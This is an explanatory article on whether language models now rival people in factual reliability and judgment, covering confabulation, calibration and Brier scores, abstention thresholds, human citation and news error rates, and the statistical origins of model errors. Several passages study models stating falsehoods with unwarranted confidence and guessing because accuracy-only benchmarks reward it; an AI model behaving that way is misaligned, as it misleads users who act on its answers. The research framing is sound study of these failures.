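# Is AI catching up with people in judgment and factual reliability?

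## The question and the measures used to answer it

A language model is a computer program that learns statistical patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to produce new text, including answers to questions. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. People ask them about medicines, contracts, history and future events, and often act on the replies. Whether that is wise depends on the chatbots' factual reliability and judgment. *Factual reliability* is how far a listener can trust a speaker's statements of fact, based on how often they are right and whether the speaker signals doubt when they may be wrong. *Judgment* is choosing a belief or an action well when the available information does not settle the matter. A doctor reading an ambiguous scan needs judgment, as does anyone estimating the chance of a recession.

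*Confabulation*, a false statement presented as fact, is the failure that draws the most attention. Most papers call it hallucination, though it has little in common with a person seeing things that are not there. For example, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

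People also make things up, misremember and bluff, and informed observers disagree about whether models are now better or worse than people in this respect. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, took the optimistic view at its first developer conference in May 2025. He said that models may confabulate less often than people do, according to Zeff's *Anthropic CEO Claims AI Models Hallucinate Less Than Humans* (2025). Business Today's *Anthropic CEO says AI hallucinates less than humans now* (2025) reports the same claim from Amodei at VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris, but limits it to well-defined questions of fact.

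Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University are more pessimistic. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), they tested 14 models as agents, which carried out tasks over many steps with tools such as search or code. Across 18 months of releases, the success rate climbed steadily but reliability rose only a little.

These positions could both be right because they rest on different comparisons. Amodei compared models with people on factual accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues compared newer models with older ones, and their measures of reliability included getting the same result on repeated runs and coping when a tool fails. A model might make fewer factual errors than most people and still be too unreliable to work on a customer database unsupervised.

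### What "reliable" can mean

Some of the disagreement is about what "reliable" means. Suppose someone asks what year an obscure bridge opened. Calling the speaker reliable could mean that they know the year, or that they can tell whether the year they have in mind is a memory or a plausible guess. It could also mean that they say so when they are unsure, or that they do something sensible about it, such as declining to answer or looking the year up. A speaker can have one of these abilities without the others.

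Knowledge is the easiest to measure. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 6,000 hard factual questions without access to search. GPT-5 answered 39% correctly and Claude 4.1 Opus 36%, but Claude had the higher combined score because GPT-5 guessed far more often when it did not have the answer.

Researchers test whether a model is more confident when its answers are right, and they can measure that confidence in two ways. They can ask the model to state how sure it is, or they can compute a figure from the probabilities it assigns to the possible next pieces of text, such as the options A, B, C and D. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) reports that studies consistently find the computed figure better than the stated one at separating right answers from wrong ones. The stated confidence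 therefore leaves out some of the information about likely errors that the model's probabilities contain.

In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) measured how often models fail to express doubt in ordinary replies. They asked five models whose weights anyone can download 142 factual questions, first in full and then with the key reference removed, so that a question about Geronimo's tribe became a question about "this chief". When the reference was missing, the models asked for clarification about a third of the time. Otherwise they answered, and 52% of those answers were wrong. Across both versions, three quarters of the wrong answers contained no hedge, not even "I think". The models hedged 25% of the time when wrong and 11% when right, so a hedge was a weak sign of error. The instructions asked for accurate and *concise* answers, which may have reduced expressions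 of doubt. The study also ran its reasoning models at their lowest setting, and none of the five was among the strongest models of late 2026.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) separated models' confidence from their decisions about whether to answer. The researchers gave models 1,000 questions with four options each and recorded the confidence behind every choice. Then they repeated the questions with *abstention* allowed, meaning that the model could decline to answer. Four models abstained mainly where their earlier confidence had been low, which is the pattern a confidence cut-off would produce. One of the models, Gemma 3 27B, abstained less when the researchers artificially strengthened its internal confidence signal and more when they weakened it. A fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, abstained on only 4% of the questions,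 too few to analyse. Confidence and the cut-off are separate, so a model with good confidence estimates still makes bad decisions if its cut-off is badly placed.

Deciding whether to abstain is about the simplest decision a speaker can make under uncertainty. Forecasts, diagnoses and legal advice require more, but they also depend on a sense of how likely one is to be right and how bad it would be to be wrong.

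### Improvement and a closing gap

If people score H on a task and a model scores M, the gap between them is H − M. To claim that the gap is closing, one needs H and also M at two different dates, all measured on the same task with the same scoring.

Many benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks on which researchers compare models, provide only the model's score, M. Suppose that score rises from 20% to 40%. If experts score 90%, the gap has narrowed from 70 points to 50. If they score 42%, it has narrowed from 22 points to 2. If the people who would otherwise do the task score 5%, the model was already ahead and its lead has grown. The rise is real progress in all three cases, but we can't tell from the model's score alone which case holds.

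Scores can also change when the models haven't. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis, the testing firm behind AA-Omniscience, revised its question set to remove questions that had become too easy for models. Most models then scored lower, and the firm's *AA-Omniscience v1.1* attributes the drop to the new question set, not to any decline in the models. A test that is too easy creates the opposite distortion, which is at least as common a worry. If people and models both score 98%, the gap looks closed because the test can't show any difference that remains.

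Human performance needs to be measured as carefully as machine performance, but often has not been. A *human baseline* is the measured result of specified people on the same task, under stated conditions. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) examined claims that models had overtaken people at understanding language and judged them poorly grounded. Its recommendations show what had been missing: how many people answered each item, what training and instructions they had, and whether the "human score" was an average of individuals or a majority vote. The choice between an average and a majority vote can change the result. If each of three people is right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. A model that is right 85% of the time would then beat the individual average but lose to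 the majority vote.

Standards have since become stricter, at least in published guidance. *BetterBench* (2024), a scheme for grading benchmarks, gives full marks on this point only to a benchmark that states human performance and explains how its makers measured it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, asks for the statistical uncertainty of the human figure and any important difference between the test people took and the one the model took. If there is no human baseline, it asks the developer to explain why.

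In *Confidence Bench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) put the same 200 questions to 15 models and one human volunteer, and asked for confidence in the same format. The volunteer worked in a single session, with internet access and a minute per question. The results are a fair measurement of that volunteer but very little evidence about people in general.

### Counting answers

The simplest measures sort every response into one of four bins. Let c be the number of correct answers, p the number of partly correct ones, i the number of incorrect ones and a the number of abstentions, with n the total. AA-Omniscience then uses three figures, as Jackson and colleagues set them out:

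- accuracy = c / n
- hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)
- net score = 100 × (c − i) / n

Accuracy is the share of all questions, including those a model does not answer, that it gets right. The net score adds a point for each right answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and gives zero for each question the model does not answer, on a scale from −100 to 100.

The hallucination rate is the share of a model's failed questions on which it gives a wrong answer instead of a partial answer or an admission of ignorance. It is easy to misread as the share of all answers that are wrong, but its denominator leaves out the questions the model got right. Suppose one model gets 95 questions right and 4 wrong, and abstains on one. Its hallucination rate is 4/5, or 80%. Another gets 20 right and 20 wrong, and abstains on 60. Its rate is only 20/80, or 25%, although it gives five times as many wrong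 answers. The net scores, 91 and 0, rank the first model higher, as most users would.

Sadi and colleagues use a different pair of figures. *Coverage* is the share of questions that a speaker answers, and *selective risk* is the share of those answers that are wrong. They need to be read together because a speaker can lower selective risk by answering only the easiest questions.

Accuracy alone is a flawed measure because it gives an abstention the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing never lowers a score and sometimes raises it. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini answered nearly everything and was wrong more than three quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors, yet its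 accuracy was slightly lower. When the researchers stated in the question that abstaining would earn nothing, GPT-5-mini guessed too, and its accuracy rose above o4-mini's.

The net score fixes this defect, but it gives a model that refuses every question a 0. Jackson and colleagues note that this would have placed such a model fourth among the 36 they first tested, though every model they tested attempted at least 42% of the questions. A high net score is still impressive, but one just above zero is barely better than what a model would get by refusing everything.

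### Scoring a stated confidence

Counting right and wrong answers treats a hesitant wrong answer the same as a confident one. A tester can tell them apart by asking for a probability with each answer and comparing the probabilities with what turned out to be true.

*Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy: of the answers a speaker gives at 80%, 80% should be right. The usual summary is the *expected calibration error*, or ECE. The tester sorts the answers into groups with similar confidence, takes the distance between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages those distances, weighting each group by its size:

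ECE = Σ (group size / n) × |average confidence in group − accuracy in group|

An ECE of zero means perfect calibration. Because the ECE uses absolute values, it does not show whether a speaker is overconfident or underconfident, so ffrench-Constant and colleagues also report a signed gap, average confidence minus accuracy, which is positive for overconfidence. They warn that the ECE depends on how the tester draws the groups. For example, if a speaker states 90% confidence on half the questions and 50% on the other half, and gets 70% right in each half, the ECE is 0.2 with two groups. With one group, average confidence and accuracy are both 70%, so the ECE is zero.

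*Discrimination* is how well confidence separates a speaker's right answers from the wrong ones. The standard measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer came with higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Steyvers and Peters show a value of 0.778 for GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, on multiple-choice questions. The unprompted hedging that Sadi and colleagues coded had a value of 0.56, barely better than chance. The formula that Rabanser and colleagues print gives no credit for ties, so a speaker who always states the same confidence would score 0 instead of the usual 0.5.

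The *Brier score* covers calibration and discrimination in one number. With p for the stated probability and y for the outcome, 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong,

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

A lower score is better. The score works just as well for forecasts, where y records whether the event happened. It is so useful because it is a *proper scoring rule*, which means a speaker gets the best expected score by stating exactly what he or she believes. According to *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026), the score dates from a 1950 paper by Brier, and Winkler and Murphy had defined this property by 1968.

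Why squaring does this takes only a few lines. Suppose a speaker believes that an answer has a chance q of being right, and reports r. With probability q the penalty is (1 − r)², and with probability 1 − q it is r². The expected penalty is

q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = (r − q)² + q(1 − q)

*The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) gives the same expression with the signs reversed, since it treats the score as a reward. The speaker has no control over q(1 − q). The other term, (r − q)², is smallest when r equals q, so overstating or understating the belief raises the expected penalty. If the speaker's belief is 70%, the expected penalty is 0.21 for an honest report, 0.25 for a claim of 90%, and 0.30 for a claim of certainty.

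Many reasonable-looking rules lack this property. If the penalty is the plain distance between r and y instead of its square, an honest 70% has an expected penalty of 0.42, while a claim of certainty has 0.30. A speaker under that rule should round every belief above one half up to 100%, and a model trained on it would have an incentive to sound sure. The ECE has a different weakness, which is that a speaker can bring it to zero by stating the same well-chosen number every time.

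### A worked example

Three hypothetical models answer the same 100 questions, and each gets 70 right. They differ only in the confidence they assign to their answers. Uniform assigns 70% to every answer. Sorting assigns 95% to 60 answers, of which 57 are right, and 32.5% to the other 40, of which 13 are right. Inflated has the same two groups of answers, with the same number right in each, but assigns 99% to the first group and 80% to the second.

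| | Uniform | Sorting | Inflated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| ECE | 0 | 0 | 0.214 |
| Discrimination (AUROC) | 0.5 | 0.857 | 0.857 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.116 | 0.207 |

Uniform and Sorting are both perfectly calibrated. Uniform gives every answer 70% confidence, and 70% of them are right. Sorting is right on 57 of the 60 answers it gives 95% confidence, and on 13 of the 40 it gives 32.5%. Uniform's confidence levels don't help a user tell which 30 answers to distrust, but a user of Sorting can rely on 60 answers with little worry and check the other 40.

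The discrimination figure is the share of pairs, each made up of one right and one wrong answer, in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with ties counting half. Seventy right answers and 30 wrong ones make 2,100 pairs. For Sorting, the right answer has the higher confidence in 57 × 27 = 1,539 pairs, and the two are tied in 57 × 3 + 13 × 27 = 522, so the figure is (1,539 + 522/2) / 2,100 ≈ 0.857. For Uniform, every pair is a tie, so the figure is 0.5.

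Uniform has a Brier score of 0.21, the average of 70 penalties of 0.3² and 30 penalties of 0.7². Sorting's penalties add up to 57 × 0.05² + 3 × 0.95² + 13 × 0.675² + 27 × 0.325² = 11.625 over 100 answers, which gives a Brier score of 0.116.

A standard decomposition, derived step by step in *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), shows where the difference comes from:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

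The calibration error is the weighted average squared distance between confidence and accuracy in each group. The literature calls this term "reliability", which is confusing because a larger value is worse. Resolution is the weighted average squared distance between each group's accuracy and the overall accuracy. A speaker scores better when accuracy differs more between groups. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) gives the example of a classifier that predicts 80% half the time and 20% the other half, and is well calibrated in both cases. It has better resolution than a classifier that always gives the same probability. Uncertainty is overall accuracy times one minus overall accuracy, here 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Uniform has no calibration error and no resolution, so its score is 0.21. Sorting has no calibration error and a resolution of 0.6 × 0.25² +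 0.4 × 0.375² = 0.094, so its score is 0 − 0.094 + 0.21 = 0.116.

Inflated separates right answers from wrong ones exactly as well as Sorting does, because it ranks its answers the same way. But its confidence figures are far too high, and the resulting calibration error of 0.091 cancels nearly all that it gains from resolution. Its Brier score is 0.207, almost the same as Uniform's. Despite the similar scores, only Inflated's figures help identify which answers are likely to be wrong. A user who kept records could learn to read Inflated's "80%" as "about a third", but record-keeping would not help with Uniform.

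The uncertainty term can also make comparisons between people and models misleading. *PredictaBoard* (2025) points out that a predictor that always states the overall success rate q gets a Brier score of q(1 − q), so scores depend partly on how hard the questions are. On an easier set, where a model gets 90% right, stating "90%" every time earns 0.09, which is better than Sorting's 0.116 but requires no ability to tell good answers from bad. Comparing a model's Brier score on one set of questions with a person's on another therefore reveals almost nothing about which of them judges better.

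### When to answer and when to abstain

A probability is useful because it can guide a choice, and the simplest choice is whether to answer. Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs k points and an abstention earns 0. With a chance p of being right, the expected gain from answering is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × k

This is greater than zero when p(1 + k) > k, that is, when

p > k / (1 + k)

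A speaker should answer only when the chance of being right exceeds k/(1 + k), where k is the penalty for a wrong answer. With no penalty, the threshold is 0 and the speaker should always guess, which is the same problem that accuracy has as a measure. A penalty of 1, as in the net score, puts the threshold at 50%. Penalties of 3 and 9 put it at 75% and 90%.

Exam boards have long scored tests in the same way. Kalai and colleagues list India's JEE, NEET and GATE examinations, and earlier versions of the American SAT and GRE, among tests that have deducted marks for wrong answers. On a question with five options, deducting a quarter of a point for a wrong answer sets the threshold for answering at 20%. This is the chance that a blind guess is right, so blind guessing neither raises nor lowers the score on average.

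Applied to the three models above, the rule gives these totals over 100 questions, if each model acts on its own stated confidence:

| Cost of a wrong answer | Answer only above | Uniform | Sorting | Inflated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 40 | 54 | 40 |
| 3 | 75% | 0 | 48 | −20 |
| 9 | 90% | 0 | 30 | 30 |

With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, Sorting withholds its 40 weak answers and gives 57 right ones and 3 wrong ones. Its accuracy drops from 70% to 57% but its net score rises from 40 to 54, so a leaderboard that ranks by accuracy would rank it lower for making the better decision. With a penalty of 3, Uniform answers nothing, which is correct given how little it can tell about which of its answers are right. Inflated still answers everything, because even its lower confidence level, 80%, is above the 75% threshold, and it scores worse than if it had answered nothing. With a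 penalty of 9, Inflated does as well as Sorting, because the threshold happens to fall between its two groups of answers and its overconfidence therefore does no harm.

Real models have shown some of the same problem as Inflated. Kalai and colleagues appended the scoring rule to each SimpleQA question and tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, leading models of late 2025. The models abstained more as the stated stakes rose, but not enough. At stakes equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by declining every question.

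The prompts for those models at least stated the penalty for an error. People who ask a chatbot about a drug dose or a pub quiz don't state one, and the two questions call for very different confidence thresholds. Even a speaker with perfectly calibrated confidence has to work out how much a mistake would harm the person asking, because none of these formulas gives the value of k.

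## How reliable people are

Human error is best measured in published work, where others can check statements against their sources. The writers are mostly professionals with time, reference material and editors, so they probably make fewer errors than someone answering without preparation.

### Errors in published work

Medical researchers cite earlier papers to support their claims, and auditors can check whether those papers do. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) pooled 46 such audits, covering 32,074 citations, and found that 16.9% were wrong. About half of the errors (8.0% of all citations) were major, meaning that the source did not support the claim at all. In one early audit, papers made firm claims about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome but cited sources that never mentioned the condition. A typical minor error was a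 reference to "42 patients" where the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

The 16.9% includes cases that are poor practice but not false statements, such as citing a review article instead of the original study. A claim may also be true even if the cited paper doesn't support it. The 8.0% is closer to what most readers would call getting it wrong. The audits' results also varied widely, and by the review's estimate, a new audit could plausibly find anything from 5% to 46%.

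Medical authors do not seem to be improving. Baethge and Jergas found no trend in the error rate for citations published between 1984 and 2022. Their earlier review, *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015), reported a higher error rate, 25.4%, but it counted differently. Many audits reported only how many references they had checked, although authors often cite the same reference more than once. The newer review estimated the number of citations in those audits, which made the denominator larger and the error rate smaller. Applying the new method to the 28 audits from the earlier review gave an error rate of 17.0%.

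In 1936 Mitchell Charnley clipped 1,000 articles from three local American newspapers and asked the people cited in them to look for errors. They found errors in 46% of the articles. *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy* (Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl, 2012) used the same method on ten regional dailies and compared the results with Maier's large American audit. Sources found at least one factual error in 48% of 3,287 American stories, 60% of 504 Swiss ones and 52% of 154 Italian ones. Only 15% of the Italian sources replied, so the Italian figure is less reliable. Misquotations and wrong headlines were the most common errors.

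People who appear in a story are not neutral judges of it. Someone who regrets a remark may call it a misquotation, and reporters often dispute the errors their sources report. Neue Zürcher Zeitung (2006) warned that error rates based on sources' reports might therefore be somewhat exaggerated. However, when researchers in Ireland fact-checked 54 newspaper items themselves, they found errors in 29, about the same rate as sources reported.

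Newspapers also rarely correct their errors. Slate describes another analysis by Maier, in which sources found 2,615 factual errors in 1,220 stories. The papers had printed corrections for 23 of those stories, less than 2%.

The newspaper figure is the share of *stories* with at least one error, while the medical figure is the share of *citations* that are wrong, so the two don't show that journalists are three times as error-prone as medical researchers. Suppose a story contains 30 checkable facts and errors are independent. A 48% chance of at least one error then means only about 2% of the facts are wrong. A medical paper with 30 citations, each with a 16.9% chance of being wrong, would have at least one bad citation more than 99% of the time. The same problem arises with models, since a long answer has more chances to contain an error than a short one.

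The checkers make mistakes too. Seven of the medical audits measured agreement between two checkers with kappa, a scale on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The average was 0.73, which is good but allows for many disputed cases.

People's mistakes affect tests of models because people usually write the answer keys. If 5% of a key is wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 95%, and one that repeats the annotators' mistakes can score higher. Some questions also don't have a single right answer. One of six film questions in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) is which animal is on the bow of the pirate ship in *Asterix and Obelix*. The key gives a sea monster or a griffin, and also accepts a dragon or a bird. Claude Sonnet 4.6 replied that the artist drew different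 figureheads in different albums, which may be the most informative answer but isn't in the key.

None of these error rates describes the general public, whose accuracy varies by country. In an OECD survey, 40,765 people in 21 countries tried to tell true statements from false ones. Swissinfo's *Swiss found to be gullible regarding fake news* reports that people in Finland, the UK and Norway did best, and those in Colombia and Brazil did worst.

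### How sure people are

People can also mislead by sounding surer than they should. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) summarises research finding that people are overconfident on average, and more so as questions get harder. On easy questions, they are often underconfident. Psychologists call this pattern the *hard-easy effect*, and Lichtenstein and Fischhoff described it in 1977.

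Some explanations of over- and underconfidence rely on motives, such as a wish to think well of oneself. Michael and colleagues favour a simpler, statistical one, in which confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy. Suppose that Anna averages 70% on quizzes and can only partly tell how hard a particular quiz is. It makes sense for her to keep her estimates fairly close to 70%. If she moves them halfway towards her actual score, she will estimate 60% on a hard quiz where she gets 50%, and 80% on an easy quiz where she gets 90%. She is overconfident by 10 points on the hard quiz and underconfident by 10 on the easy one, even though neither vanity nor false modesty affected her estimates.

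In general, let *a* be her accuracy on a given quiz, *A* her average accuracy over all quizzes, and *s* the fraction of the difference between them that shows up in her confidence. Then

average confidence = A + s(a − A)

overconfidence = average confidence − a = (1 − s)(A − a)

When *s* is below 1, people are overconfident on quizzes harder than average and underconfident on easier ones. Over all quizzes, their overconfidence averages zero. So noise can explain the hard-easy effect, but it can explain overall overconfidence only if researchers tend to pick questions harder than the ones people are used to.

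Benchmark makers in AI research look for questions that models get wrong, so their tests are quite likely to be harder than everyday questions. People who take such a test will tend to look more overconfident than they are in daily life. Models' results may be distorted in the same way, since Michael and colleagues found a hard-easy effect in models as well.

### Amodei's claim

Amodei made his remark at the developer conference in answer to a question. According to Gülen (2025), in *AI might be hallucinating less than humans do*, this was at a press briefing, during a discussion of artificial general intelligence. Amodei said that it depended on the measure, but "I suspect that AI models probably hallucinate less than humans". He added that the models hallucinate in more surprising ways.

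The evidence is thin. Business Today mentions internal tests in which Claude 3.5 beat people on structured factual quizzes, but gives no scores and does not describe the questions or the people. The account is also doubtful, because it places the remarks about these tests at the VivaTech fair in June 2025, but the article is dated 26 May.

The definition of hallucination also matters. Business Today quotes Amodei as defining it as "confidently saying something that's wrong", which excludes errors that come with a warning. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) reviewed papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 of the papers' first authors. All but one said researchers should separate hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four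 said their own work did so.

Even with an agreed definition, a wrong answer doesn't show what a person knows. Kim and colleagues use a classic example from psychology. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people say "two", although they know that it was Noah's ark. By Amodei's definition they have hallucinated, but they would have answered a slightly different question correctly.

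The strongest objection to the claim was that nobody could check it. Novyny.LIVE's *Anthropic stated that AI models "hallucinate" less than humans* pointed out that most tests compare models with each other, not with people, and cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as holding the opposite view. Wee (2025), in *Can't help hallucinating*, drew on the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus to argue that people and models make errors for different reasons. This doesn't refute a claim about how *often* they make errors, but it matters because people have had a lifetime of practice at spotting human errors and much less at spotting a fluent citation to a case that doesn't exist. Anthropic's lawyers had to apologise for a false citation that Claude had put into a court filing.

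The closest later test covers summaries, a narrower task. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared summaries by people with those of five leading models from early 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Four automatic methods split each summary into single claims and checked them against outside sources. People scored higher on all four, by an average of 0.04 to 0.13. On one of the five document collections, about science news, the result depended on what counted as an error. People scored below the models' average if every claim missing from the source document counted as an error, because human writers often add true background information.

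This is evidence against Amodei's claim for that kind of writing, but it is little help in judging short questions of fact, where he was most confident. The film questions from Marcoccia and colleagues slightly support his claim. People without AI got about 28% right, while GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash all failed the hardest question but were often right on the other five. However, six questions about obscure film details are a tiny sample, and some of the models' replies drew on web pages and images.

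### People with a chatbot at hand

Marcoccia and colleagues studied whether having an AI to ask makes people less willing to say "I don't know"; they did not set out to compare people with models. In five experiments, they gave 3,132 people recruited online the six film questions and always let them decline to answer. Some could also consult an AI, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers chose the model and the questions so that its answers would nearly always be wrong.

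In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people with access to it declined 6%. In the second, which replaced the live model with recorded wrong answers, the rates were 44% and 3%. In the later experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining. The net score follows the same rule, so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%.

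In the fourth experiment (Study 3), those participants got a reminder of the rule before every question. The shares of wrong answers and the net scores below are calculated from the reported rates of declining to answer and of answering correctly.

| | Declined | Right | Wrong | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money | 32% | 28% | 40% | −12 |
| No AI, money | 41% | 27% | 32% | −5 |
| AI, no money | 2% | 11% | 87% | −76 |
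| AI, money | 8% | 16% | 76% | −60 |

Even the people without AI would have done better by declining to answer every question, and a financial incentive only partly corrected this. Their hallucination rate by AA-Omniscience's measure was about 56% without the incentive, and with AI it was 98%. The researchers counted a hedged guess such as "green?" as an answer, so these figures somewhat overstate how often people presented a guess as fact.

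Across the three experiments that reported accuracy, people without money at stake got 27.5% right on their own and 9.2% with AI. They answered more questions with AI but got fewer right, so some must have given up a correct answer, or one they could have reached, for the AI's wrong one. Only one experiment asked about confidence. Without AI or money at stake, average confidence was 29.6 out of 100, close to the 28% of answers that were right. With AI, it rose to 75.9, while accuracy was 10%.

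Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people cannot have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the advice was usually wrong. But the participants didn't know that. Chatbots are right about most things that people ask them, and the leading models were often right even on five of these six questions. Confidence of 76 out of 100 might have been reasonable with one of those models. The experiments show that people were bad at noticing that this particular adviser was unreliable, but the researchers say that how people behave when the advice is usually good is still an open question.

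Having money at stake helped somewhat in the fourth experiment, where participants who did asked for advice on an average of 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 for the others, and got more questions right. The researchers had predicted that access to AI would weaken the effect of money on people's willingness to decline, but they found no significant evidence of this in the three experiments that tested it. When advice appeared automatically in the last experiment, as it now often does in search engines, the rate of declining among participants without money at stake fell from 35% to 1%.

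Shaw and Nave found similar results in experiments that Marcoccia and colleagues describe. Shaw and Nave secretly varied how accurate an AI was, and people who consulted it when it was wrong became less accurate but more confident. AI errors get past professionals too. According to Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026), the New York Times found invented or misattributed quotes in *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI reshapes reality. Axios also cites a study that found service workers left AI output unchecked mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors.

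This makes people an unstable reference point. Step 3.5 Flash got almost none of the film questions right, so it trailed people without AI by nearly 28 points, but it trailed people who could consult it by only about 9. Someone who used the second group as the human baseline would conclude that the model had almost caught up, when it had only lowered people's scores. An accurate chatbot would raise the human score instead, which would hide the model's progress.

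This problem largely doesn't affect the older audits, because the European newspaper survey dates from 2008 and the medical citations run only to 2022. Baethge and Jergas suggest that their estimate may be among the last that AI has barely affected. If a new audit found fewer bad citations, it would be hard to tell whether authors had become more careful or their software had improved.

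## How a language model comes to state falsehoods, and what it can tell about its own knowledge

Language models come to state falsehoods in a different way from people, largely through the two stages of their training. In *pretraining*, a developer fits a model to a huge body of text to produce a *base model*. In *post-training*, the developer turns the base model into an assistant, using example conversations, people's ratings of its replies and tasks that a computer can mark.

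### How pretraining produces errors

During pretraining, the model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. Training adjusts the model to reduce a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next. The penalty becomes very large when p is close to zero, so the model does best by giving every continuation roughly the probability with which it occurs.

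Suppose a text gives an obscure chemist's name, followed by "was born on". The model has learned from many other birthdays that a date comes next. If this chemist's birthday was not in its training data, nothing favours any particular date, and giving each of the 365 dates a probability of about 1/365 minimises the expected penalty. When the model completes the sentence, it draws one of those dates. The date is wrong 364 times out of 365, and it looks just like the birthdays the model gets right.

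In their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues turned this idea into a theorem. It rests on the observation that producing true statements is at least as hard as recognising them. Imagine a list in which half the statements come from the training text, which the proof assumes to be free of errors, and the other half is a random selection from E plausible falsehoods. Any language model can judge this list if it accepts each statement to which it gives a probability above 1/E. Let m be the share of the list that this judge gets wrong, and V the number of valid statements. Then, among the statements that the model itself generates,

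error rate ≥ 2m − V/E − δ

Here δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and the total probability of those statements in the text.

The proof bounds the judge's two kinds of error, accepting a falsehood and rejecting a valid statement. The model gives each accepted falsehood a probability above 1/E, so the share of falsehoods that the judge accepts is at most the probability that the model generates one of them. The share of true text that the judge rejects is at most δ more than the probability that the model gives to everything the judge rejects. That probability consists of the probability of the remaining falsehoods plus at most V/E for valid statements. The two shares add up to 2m, because the two halves of the list have equal weight in m. So the model's total probability of generating a falsehood is at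 least 2m − V/E − δ.

Both subtracted terms are usually small. A birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so V/E is tiny. If δ were large, simply scaling the probabilities of the accepted statements up or down would reduce the training penalty, so a well-trained base model should have little of this miscalibration.

### Facts that appear only once

For facts that follow no pattern, the error rate depends on how much of the subject never came up in training. Alan Turing found a way to estimate this from the facts that came up exactly once. Suppose a text mentions Ann's birthday four times, Ben's three times, and Cara's, Dev's and Eli's once each. Three of the ten mentions are of birthdays that appear only once, so Turing's estimate is a 30% chance that the next mention will be about someone new.

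Kalai and colleagues used this estimate to put a floor under the error rate. Let s be the share of one-offs among N training examples, and W the number of possible wrong answers to each question. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

If a base model is trained on 100 million statements about birthdays and a fifth of them appear only once, the subtracted terms are 0.005 and 0.015, so a perfectly calibrated model would be wrong at least 18% of the time. With only a million statements, the second subtracted term grows to 0.118 and the minimum error rate drops to about 8%. The paper also describes a calibrated method whose error rate is at most about 20% in the larger case, so the 18% bound is close to the best a calibrated model can do there.

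The number of one-offs matters because it indicates how many other facts were missing from the model's training data. The model might still get every one-off right.

The theorem allows for training text that sometimes answers "I don't know", but a calibrated model gives that answer only as often as the text does. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) point out in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* that base models learn from authoritative writing on the internet and rarely express doubt.

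None of this proves that every language model must confabulate, though some researchers have argued that they all must. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof by Xu and colleagues that no computable model can be right on all inputs. Kalai and colleagues reply that a program with a calculator and a fixed database of answers would never confabulate if it answered "I don't know" to everything else. Such a program would imitate human text very badly, so its δ would be large.

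Another problem is how to define truth. *Innovation* (2026) notes that the earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Vempala, defines a fact as anything that belongs to the distribution of the training documents. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would be hallucinating if it produced a true statement that Wikipedia lacks. Conversely, real training text contains falsehoods, which a model can learn as easily as facts.

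Some errors come from how models receive text, not from missing facts. Asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials. Models receive text in chunks, such as D/EEP/SEE/K, so they can't simply look at the letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and got the right answer, 1.
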